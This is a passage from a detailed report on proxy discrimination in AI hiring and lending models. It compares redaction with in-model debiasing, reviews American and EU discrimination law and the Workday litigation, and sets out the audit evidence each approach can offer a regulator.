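A rubric also takes a lot of work to make. The team studied the programme's guidelines, watched officers at work, attended committee discussions and revised the rubric several times. A shorter list might still prevent most unfair treatment. When the team kept a random tenth of the rubric models' inputs, measured bias stayed near zero, but the admitted class was weaker than with the full set. The hotel could probably use far fewer measures for a front-desk job than a university needs for a public policy degree, though it would have to check that it hadn't left out something important.

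The hotel would also have to be careful about what it put in its rubric. One of the essay measures is grammatical correctness, and if the hotel copied it, the language model might mark Robinson down for her dialect. Isley and colleagues tested their rubric by swapping signs of gender, which couldn't reveal a penalty for dialect.

### Does erasing gender force equal selection?

Isley and colleagues object to removing all information about gender because it forces equal selection rates even when one group is better qualified. This is also their main argument against concept erasure and adversarial training.

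Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for 40 places, and 30 of the women and 10 of the men are strong candidates. The best choice is to admit those 40 people. But equal selection rates would mean admitting 20 women and 20 men, so even a model that ranks everyone perfectly within each group would reject 10 strong women and admit 10 weak men.

Any method that selects both groups at the same rate must make errors if the groups have different shares of qualified people. If the selection rate is *s* and a share *q* of one group is qualified, at least |*s* − *q*| of that group must get the wrong decision. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least the difference between their shares of qualified people, a bound that *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) cites in a similar argument. Here the shares are 30 and 10 percent, and the error rate is 10 percent in each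 group, so the total is exactly the minimum of 20. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) states the result as a bound on one group, whose error rate must be at least half the difference between the shares.

The argument is correct but applies only to complete independence, and most practical edits remove much less of the dependence. After a LEACE edit, a score that is a weighted sum of the edited numbers has the same average in both groups, but selection rates can still differ. If half the women score 80 and half score 40, while every man scores 60, both groups average 60. With a cutoff of 70, the employer selects half the women and none of the men.

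The affine edit that Karvonen and Marks used likewise leaves later layers able to use any other differences between applicants. Their experiment can't show whether the edit brings selection rates closer together when qualifications differ, because they put every name on the same CVs.

How much harm a partial edit does depends on how strongly gender and qualifications are associated. A simple example from He and colleagues shows where ordinary LEACE does the most harm. In admissions terms, it makes strong members of the better qualified group harder to tell from weak members of the other group, while comparisons within a group suffer less. In their tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, erasing an attribute separately among similar cases improved on ordinary LEACE mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated. If men and women who apply to the hotel have nearly the same experience,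 erasing gender should do little harm.

The first version of Isley and colleagues' study left erasure out of the experiments because of erasure's theoretical limitations. The December 2026 revision added models in which every number in the embedding was uncorrelated with gender. This is equivalent to equal averages, so it is a fair test of a partial edit. These models admitted a lower-scoring class than the rubric models and showed moderate bias in the swap test.

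The earlier example of the hotel's two-number embedding suggests why a model can still react to signs of gender after gender has been erased. The combination left after erasure, "experience + 0.2 × name", gives anyone with a Black name two extra points to make up for the difference in average experience. An auditor who swapped the names would detect those two points as bias. The edit probably did something similar in the admissions data, compensating for differences between the men and women who applied.

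So the objection has some force in practice, even though the proof doesn't cover partial edits. But the result comes from one simple edit to one kind of embedding, and nobody has tried the versions by He and colleagues or by Karvonen and Marks on these applications.

### Redaction against in-model debiasing, and both together

Three other studies compare the two defences directly. Redaction worked much better than an instruction to ignore gender on the Japanese-format CVs that Hoffstedde and colleagues tested. The instruction reduced the gender gap somewhat in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gap grew in Llama 3.3 70B. These CVs were easy to redact because the name was the main sign of gender and the software found every name.

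The other two studies trained scoring models on the same 24,000 synthetic CVs. Each CV has a short biography and measured competencies, and its true score depends on the competencies and the field of work, not on gender. *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023) explains that the dataset's makers created a second, biased set of scores by penalising the women. Both studies used the biased scores for training and the true scores for checking.

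Peña and colleagues compared adversarial training with redaction guided partly by the model. They estimated how much each word in the biographies contributed to a biased model's scores, masked influential words that seemed to stand in for gender, along with the names, and retrained the model. The influential words included "husband" and "children", which were not on the original list of words to remove.

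With BERT, women made up 31 percent of the top 500 candidates with no defence, 49 percent after masking and 46 percent after adversarial training. The true proportion was about half. But the shortlist after adversarial training included 83 percent of the candidates with the highest true scores, compared with 75 percent after masking and 71 percent with no defence. The results for RoBERTa were similar.

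I would treat that 83 percent with some caution, because a BERT model trained on the true scores found only 78 percent. Removing bias can't by itself explain why a model trained on biased scores did better than one trained on unbiased scores. The extra training objective may have helped in some unrelated way, for example by making the model rely less on the biographies and more on the competencies.

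The clearest test of a combination comes from Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*. They used nine embedding models and tried every combination of original or redacted biographies with ordinary or adversarial training. Redaction reduced the accuracy with which a classifier could predict gender from 97 percent or more to between 75 and 80 percent. These are the averages across the nine models for the 100 candidates with the highest predicted scores:

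| Biographies | Training | Women per 100 men in the top 100 | Best candidates found | Gap between men and women in best candidates found (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 28 | 67% | 54 |
| Original | Adversarial | 55 | 76% | 31 |
| Redacted | Ordinary | 75 | 74% | 16 |
| Redacted | Adversarial | 76 | 78% | 19 |

"Best candidates" are those in the top 100 by true score, and the percentages average the results for men and women. The first column of numbers always divides the smaller group by the larger, so 100 would mean equal numbers.

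Redaction alone did more for fairness than adversarial training alone, even though the researchers let the models using original biographies lose more accuracy on the biased scores to become fairer. Adding adversarial training to redaction improved the search for good candidates by about four points, but it narrowed the gap between men and women for some embedding models and widened it for others. The true top 100 contained only about 50 people of each sex, so a single candidate changes one group's result by about two points, and the three-point difference between the last two rows is too small to mean much.

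Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training can complement redaction but not replace it. Their results and those of Peña and colleagues support this for the synthetic CVs. But both defences would probably lose more accuracy in a real company than they do on those CVs. The candidate's field of work is the only information in the biography that affects the true score, so redaction can remove many words without losing anything relevant. The men and women are also equally qualified by design, so pushing their scores together does no harm. Neither condition held for Isley and colleagues' real applicants, and there the approved list did better than both redaction and erasure.

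## What do discrimination laws require of systems that use proxies?

American discrimination law limits the reasons for which an employer may reject people and, in many cases, the effects its methods may have on different groups. It doesn't specify whether the hotel should hide Keisha Robinson's college from its model or train the model to ignore it. The European Union has similar rules and has added duties specific to AI.

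### Deliberate and accidental proxies

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, forbids employers to reject people because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This ban covers disparate treatment through a deliberate proxy, such as marking down Spelman graduates to hire fewer Black women.

But an employer may use a proxy for reasons unrelated to the protected attribute. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a 62-year-old man argued that his employer had dismissed him to stop him from qualifying for a pension. Older workers tend to have longer service, but the Supreme Court held that acting on length of service is not the same as acting on age. The Court left open whether an employer discriminates by age if it targets people close to a pension because it assumes they are old. Under this theory, the reason for using a proxy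 matters more than how strongly it correlates with the protected attribute.

A legal theory that depends on the reasons for a decision is hard to apply to models. If the hotel's model gives Robinson a lower score because of her dialect and nobody at the hotel wanted that, she will struggle to prove intent.

Title VII protects majority and minority groups on the same terms. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected an extra burden that some courts had placed on majority-group plaintiffs. A White or male applicant could therefore sue over the small advantage that many recent models give to Black and female names.

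Disparate impact covers accidental proxies better. The Supreme Court recognised the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which concerned a company that required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

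1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Robinson would challenge the scoring model at the first step. At the third step, she might propose a rubric like the one Isley and colleagues built, but she would have to show that it picks equally good receptionists.

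### Impact ratios and the four-fifths guideline

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain a rule of thumb for the first step. If a group's impact ratio is below four-fifths, or 0.8, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of a disparate impact. Suppose the hotel interviews 30 of 100 White applicants and 21 of 100 Black applicants:

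0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

The hotel would fall below the guideline and might have to justify its model. That would not by itself make the hotel liable, and an employer with a ratio of 0.85 could still be found liable. The numbers may also be too small for the ratio to mean much. If the hotel interviewed three of ten White applicants and two of ten Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.67, but interviewing one more Black applicant would make the rates equal.

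For a given gap in percentage points, the ratio is lower when the employer is more selective. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates give a ratio of 0.67. GPT-3.5-turbo had a similar gap but accepted about nine in ten candidates, so its ratio is 0.98. Both figures come from matched applications, whereas the guideline concerns real applicants, whose qualifications may differ.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

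Executive Order 14281, which President Trump issued in April 2025, directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). By September 2025, there were reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, would end investigations of complaints that alleged only disparate impact. *Scott Condemns Rescission of Affirmative Action Guidance*, from Congressman Bobby Scott's office, describes these reports and his objections.

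The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further on June 9, 2026. It concluded that the EEOC's rules on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent. The office did not call for the courts to strike down Title VII. It proposed reading the disparate-impact provision as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination, with three limits:

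- An employer need only show that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high-school diplomas count as job-related unless the applicant shows otherwise.
- The applicant must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and must allege specific facts about this from the start of the case.
- The alternative must work as well as the employer's method, taking account of cost and other burdens.

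These limits would make the second step much easier for employers. The presumption in favour of diplomas is striking because a diploma requirement was one of the two Duke Power practices that the Court ruled against in *Griggs*. The third limit would also hurt Robinson, since a rubric that took the hotel months to develop might fail on cost alone.

The office's main argument is that almost every hiring method affects groups differently, so holding employers liable for results pushes them to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court required a strong inference of intentional discrimination in voting-rights cases. Former EEOC leaders reply that the Court has applied both of Title VII's theories for many years without finding them in conflict. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they also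 object that the office relies on a concurring opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

The opinion has less legal force than a judgment or a statute. It binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains. Private disparate-impact claims remain available unless courts rule otherwise, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*. Robinson would have to file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but she would not need the agency's support. The opinion does not cover age claims, because they come under a different statute.

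The four-fifths guideline is losing official support too. NT Lakis reports that the federal government's personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations, effective July 31, 2026. The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Guidelines, and the National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Even without the Guidelines, a court could look at selection rates.

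Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes the resulting difficulty for employers. A company that stops measuring its selection rates may miss a problem that a private plaintiff later finds. If it measures them and then changes its model to improve them, the Justice Department may regard that change as discrimination.

### Credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. Since 1977 the Act's main regulation, Regulation B, had referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes.

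The bureau argues that the Act lacks the language about effects found in other statutes, and that the Federal Reserve originally based the disparate-impact test only on legislative history (quoted in Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*). NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* replies that Congress, the courts and regulators had accepted the theory for fifty years.

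Private borrowers can still ask a court to recognise disparate impact, and according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. This would be harder for borrowers than for job applicants, because Congress never wrote disparate impact into the credit statute as it did into Title VII.

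A mortgage lender that uses postcodes still faces federal disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. A personal lender like the one Coots and colleagues studied may not. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the rule matters most for credit cards, car finance, personal loans and some business lending, and it leaves state laws unchanged. A lender that picks postcodes to exclude Black borrowers breaks federal law whether it offers mortgages or personal loans.

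### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most important American case so far about proxies in hiring software. Workday sells human resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

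Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first allowed much of the case to proceed in July 2024. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she held that a software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. She had asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out everyone from historically Black colleges. The employers using it would not know, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor was.

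Lin also found it plausible that Workday's tools could detect Mobley's race and age from proxies (his college, his graduation in 1995 and his work history). She let his disparate-impact claims continue but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has discriminatory effects is not the same as intending them. Mobley may ask to restore the dismissed claims if he finds evidence of intent.

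In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday. In March 2026 Lin confirmed that the federal age law covers job applicants as well as employees, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately.

Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 dealt with new versions of the complaint. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, set out what she decided:

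- **California law:** The plaintiffs' claims can proceed even where the applicants and jobs were in other states, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its Californian headquarters.
- **Disability:** One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, can pursue a claim that the tools used medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery as proxies for ill health. Workday had argued that the court never gave her permission to add this theory, and Lin disagreed.
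- **Race:** Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, because she had not asked permission to add it. The claim about Black applicants was unaffected.
- **Workday's own hiring:** Lin struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to choose its own staff. The plaintiffs had no permission to add that either.

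The ruling did not find that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, or that it used medical leave as a proxy. Workday denies the claims and told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Looking only at qualifications doesn't rule out the use of proxies, since an applicant's college and work history are qualifications that are also evidence of race or age.

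Workday also says that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot see the results. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had curated it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

The next dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability could include millions. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to refuse those classes and break up the group bringing the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs reported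 the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison is somewhat persuasive, because a feature that is switched off can't cause a rejection. But people who join such a lawsuit have mostly had little success with any employer, so the court can't tell from their accounts whether the features changed the rejection rate. It would need selection rates for all applicants, with and without each feature. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

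### States and cities

State and local laws have become more important as federal agencies withdraw. Three of the best known approach the problem in different ways:

| Law | Inputs | Testing | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | No restrictions | Independent audit within the past year | Employer must publish impact ratios, with no minimum |
| California's employment rules | Forbid the use of proxies that discriminate | Optional, but can count as evidence | Cover discriminatory effects |
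| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | No list of forbidden inputs | Impact assessments | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination |

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The auditor compares selection rates if the tool selects candidates, or the share of each group that scores above the overall median if the tool gives scores.

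Using the median can hide a disparity among higher scores. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply to a New York hotel, and 50 from each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the hotel interviews only applicants who score above 70, and 20 White and 10 Black applicants do, the ratio of interview rates is 0.5.

An employer can comply with Local Law 144 while publishing a very low ratio, although the figure might help someone sue under another law. The audit the law requires doesn't cover age or disability, so it would not address most of the Workday claims. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, and that the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025.

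California's employment rules, in force since October 2025, come closest to regulating proxies directly. They define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, and bar employers from using discriminatory automated systems or selection criteria, including proxies. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. A strong correlation alone doesn't make an input unlawful, so a hotel could still ask whether an applicant speaks Spanish if the job requires it.

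Outcome data can reveal disparities that an audit of names would miss. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used one vendor's platform. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates, or about 1% of all applications, would have advanced if the platform had recommended every racial group at the same rate. The estimate suggests a disparate impact but doesn't identify the proxies responsible or show whether the employers could justify the difference.

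Colorado's 2024 law was more ambitious and imposed duties on both developers and users of high-risk systems. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026 while it reconsidered those duties, so the 2024 text isn't a reliable guide to a Colorado employer's current obligations. Connecticut's change is narrower. According to Mills, since October 1, 2026, employers there can't defend against a discrimination claim on the grounds that AI made the decision.

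### The European Union

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU law sets no fixed ratio, such as four-fifths, for deciding whether a disadvantage is large enough to count.

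These categories resemble the American ones, but direct discrimination doesn't require intent. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. A proxy tied closely enough to a protected attribute can therefore count as the attribute itself. Weerts and colleagues apply similar reasoning to algorithms, so the direct category could be important for models that find such proxies by themselves.

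In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put meters about six metres up in a district where most residents were Roma, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons connected with the residents' ethnicity. Otherwise, it could still be indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. A lender that gives worse terms in one district would face the same two questions.

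Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most discrimination statutes don't apply when an AI system sorts people into new classes that don't correlate with any protected attribute, even if the result is unfair.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative. A hotel that uses such a system must make sure that any input data it controls meet the same standard.

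The Act thus regulates data and testing, and leaves outcomes mostly to the equality laws. It doesn't ban postcodes or set a limit on leakage. Ceccon and colleagues observe that the Act requires providers to show sufficient efforts against bias but doesn't say how. The word "representative" might also lead a provider to concentrate on missing members of a group, although in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments proxies combined with label bias could do more harm.

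An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The equality laws already apply to all these systems.

Testing for racial bias usually requires data on race, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations, and delete it once they had corrected the bias. Sex is not classed as especially sensitive data, so a provider can test for sex bias under the ordinary data protection rules.

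The European Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment would have replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" and extended the permission to companies that use AI systems and to systems that are not high-risk. National governments wanted to restore the stricter test. A provider that meets the stricter test would satisfy either wording, but a hotel that only uses a system should check the amended text before it collects data on applicants' race for this purpose.

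### Whether debiasing is itself discrimination

Most in-model debiasing needs information about race or sex at some point, and some lawyers would call using it disparate treatment. The dispute is largely over *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, then discarded the results because White candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing the exam would have made it liable for disparate impact.

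The Office of Legal Counsel reads such cases broadly, arguing that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because it harms "the members of the racial group who are balanced down". By this reasoning, an employer that retrains its model to select more Black applicants discriminates against the White applicants who lose places, even if the finished model never receives anyone's race.

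The argument would also apply to some forms of isolation. If a company removes commuting distance because it wants a different racial mix, it has changed a neutral rule for a racial reason. But the office lists blind auditions as presumptively job-related, so it evidently doesn't object to hiding people's identities in itself. A hotel that removes names so that nobody can react to them faces much less legal risk than one that removes a useful predictor to reach a target.

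Defenders of debiasing can also rely on *Ricci*. The Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to provide a fair opportunity for everyone regardless of race. New Haven acted after candidates had studied for the exam and earned their results, whereas a vendor that corrects its model before anyone applies takes away no one's result. If the hotel scored this month's applicants, disliked the racial mix and rescored them with a retrained model, its position would be much closer to New Haven's.

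The other argument for debiasing is that a model already treats people differently by race if it gives lower scores to applicants with Black-sounding names. A developer can't find and remove this effect without knowing which names suggest which race. Forbidding this use of race would protect the discrimination that Title VII exists to prevent. The argument is strong when the aim is to give each applicant the same score under any name, but weaker when the aim is equal selection rates, because groups of applicants may differ in their qualifications.

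How a method works therefore matters more than whether it uses race during training:

- **Training on matched pairs** favours neither group by design, so it is probably the easiest method to defend.
- **Editing activations to a midpoint**, as Karvonen and Marks did, treats the two groups symmetrically. But the edit also changed some models' overall interview rates, so some rejected applicants might argue that they lost interviews because of a racial adjustment.
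- **Making group averages equal** can give equally qualified people different scores. In the earlier two-number example, experienced Black applicants ended up with a higher value than experienced White ones, which a White applicant could use as evidence of disparate treatment.
- **Adding points or using a different cutoff for each race** is the clearest violation. In 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting the results of employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

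Employers have also lost some protection for affirmative action. The Supreme Court allowed certain voluntary plans in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). Employers who relied in good faith on the EEOC's guidelines for such plans had a defence. The agency withdrew the guidelines effective July 6, 2026, which removed that defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The withdrawal does not reverse the two decisions, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later cases may have undermined those decisions. The Supreme Court has not decided how any of these cases apply to training a model.

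The AI Act's permission to process sensitive data makes it easier to find and correct bias in Europe, but doesn't authorise preferential treatment. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that let an employer choose the man if there were specific reasons in his favour. A European vendor could therefore use data on ethnicity to stop names from affecting its model's output, but using the same data to give one group an automatic advantage would be much riskier.

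## What can each approach prove to a regulator?

Suppose a regulator asks the hotel to show that its software didn't discriminate against Keisha Robinson. The hotel could make four different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence under isolation | Evidence under in-model debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| The model never received her name | Data-flow records, access logs and saved inputs | None, because the model receives the name by design |
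| Changing her name would not change the decision | Both versions of an application are identical after redaction | A correspondence audit with many pairs |
| Nobody could infer her race from what the model received | Particular classifiers tried to predict race and failed | None for the input, though classifiers can test the model's activations |
| Outcomes don't differ unduly between groups | Selection rates for real applicants whose race is known | The same |

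The model's own explanations are poor evidence for any of these claims, since names can change decisions without appearing in the stated reasons.

### The model never received her name

A data-flow record lists every component, what it may read and what it passes on. Access logs show which account opened which file, and when. If the scoring model's account never had permission to open the folder of applications, and the logs show that it never opened it, the raw file can't have reached the model from there. The hotel should also save the exact text the model received about each applicant. A regulator could then check Robinson's entry for her name, which takes minutes and requires no statistics.

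Logs cover only the routes somebody thought to log. A shared memory or a web search could give the model an applicant's name without anyone opening the folder that holds it. One way to look for such routes is to submit an application under an invented name that appears nowhere else, then search everything the model received for that name. A match proves there is a leak, but the absence of one is weaker evidence, because another application might take a different route.

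Logs also can't show that the redactor caught everything. The program that San Francisco's prosecutors tried missed about three details in each police report, so a suspect's surname could have remained in the redacted text even if the logs were perfect. Someone has to read a sample of the saved inputs to estimate how often the redactor misses something.

California employers may have to keep much of this material anyway. According to the law firm Proskauer, the state's four-year record-keeping rule covers data about individual applicants and about decisions and outcomes. The rule probably covers the saved inputs, which could help Robinson's lawyer as easily as the hotel's.

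In-model debiasing can't support this claim, because the vendor's logs would show that the model received the name "Keisha". The vendor can only argue about what the model did with the name.

### Changing her name would not change the decision

A vendor that relies on debiasing has to support this claim with a correspondence audit, and the strength of the audit depends on its size. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *d* the share of pairs in which the two versions get different decisions, and *g* the gap in selection rates. Each pair adds 1, −1 or 0 to the total from which the auditor calculates the gap, and the 95 percent margin of error is

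1.96 × √((*d* − *g*²) / *n*)

When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, 5.8 percent of pairs got different decisions and the gap was 2.12 percentage points. With their 24,024 pairs, the margin is

1.96 × √((0.058 − 0.0212²) / 24,024) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 points

With 1,000 pairs it would be about 1.5 points. Gao and colleagues' interval, from 1.82 to 2.43 points, is about as wide as the formula predicts, even though it also accounts for each job advertisement supplying four pairs.

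An audit of 1,000 pairs that found no gap would still be compatible with a real gap of up to 1.5 points in either direction. If the real gap were one point, such an audit would fail to find a statistically significant difference about three times in four. A vendor could truthfully report "no significant difference" because it tested too few pairs, so a regulator should ask for the margin of error. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 8,900 pairs.

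Even if the average effect is precisely estimated at zero, names may still change individual decisions in ways that cancel out. A regulator should therefore also ask for *d* and the share of decisions that change when the auditor runs identical applications twice.

Isolation needs far fewer pairs. Suppose the hotel compares the redacted versions of 1,000 pairs and they all match. If as many as 3 pairs in 1,000 generally failed to match, the probability of seeing no failures would be only

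0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The hotel can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. The name can affect a decision only when the redacted texts differ, so the gap must also be below 0.3 percentage points. The audit of GPT-3.5-turbo needed 24 times as many pairs for similar precision.

Both calculations apply only to the markers the auditor swapped and to applications like those in the test. A thousand matching pairs of short, tidy CVs would be poor evidence about long letters in which applicants mention their names in unexpected places.

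### Nobody could infer her race

This claim is false for most applicants under in-model debiasing, because the model receives their names. The vendor can claim only that race is hard to read from some part of the model's activations.

Isolation makes the claim possible but doesn't prove it. An auditor tests for leakage by training classifiers to predict race from the redacted files. If one succeeds, the claim is false, but if they all fail, a better classifier might still succeed. The earlier formula limits the gap in selection rates to 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the accuracy of the best possible classifier, but the auditor knows only the accuracy of the best one found so far. If that classifier is right 54 percent of the time, the limit appears to be 8 points. If somebody later builds one that is right 65 percent of the time, the limit rises to at least 30 points, although the files haven't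 changed.

The result can also depend on when the test takes place. Liu and colleagues tried to make race undetectable in one of the vectors that a hospital summariser computes. They tested three versions with a linear classifier, and guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time. The classifier was right 20.3 to 20.8 percent of the time partway through training and 22.7 to 23.6 percent by the end. These differences are small, and each figure has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, but accuracy rose in all three versions. A vendor that ran the leakage test early and then continued training could honestly report a result that no longer held.

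Liu and colleagues also followed a practice that a regulator could ask vendors to adopt. Before looking at the final test data, they set a limit on leakage (within 2.5 points of chance) and used separate data to choose a version that met it. Without such a rule, a vendor could try many versions and classifiers and report the most flattering combination.

Isolation leaves an auditor less to test, since nothing the model computes from the redacted file alone can reveal more about race than the file does. With in-model debiasing, the auditor has to test every layer or vector that another component might use. But few useful applications would pass a strict test, since even the rubric Isley and colleagues built let a classifier predict gender with an AUC of 0.62.

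### Outcomes do not differ unduly

Suppose the hotel's isolation works perfectly, in the sense that no names, postcodes or colleges ever reach the model. The model selects 30 percent of White applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants:

0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

The impact ratio is well below four-fifths even though the process is blind. Residual proxies might be responsible, or the groups might differ in experience, or the model might put too much weight on something irrelevant to the job. Neither the access logs nor a perfect score in a correspondence audit can show which explanation is correct.

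The ratio also has a margin of error. For selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, an approximate 95 percent interval comes from multiplying and dividing the ratio by

exp(1.96 × √((1 − *p*₁)/(*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)/(*n*₂*p*₂)))

With 100 applicants in each group, the interval runs from 0.41 to 1.09, so the data are compatible with equal treatment. With 1,000 in each group, it runs from 0.57 to 0.78, which makes chance a poor explanation. A small hotel may not receive enough applications in a year to show whether it treats the groups equally.

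Both defences need the same evidence here: the race of real applicants and the decisions made about them. The hotel would also need evidence that whatever causes the gap is relevant to the job.

### What regulators accept as evidence

Regulators have published little detail about what counts as good evidence. Sharma quotes a complaint from an interview study of American lending that there are "still no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance" from regulators. In employment, the Uniform Guidelines explain how to show that a selection method is job-related, but they may be withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its plan to withdraw them to the White House for review. The withdrawal would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

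California's rules make a test's "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" relevant in court, according to Manatt's *California Regulates AI In The Workplace*. An audit that swapped only names would be weak on scope if Robinson complained about her dialect, and an audit of last year's model would be weak on recency.

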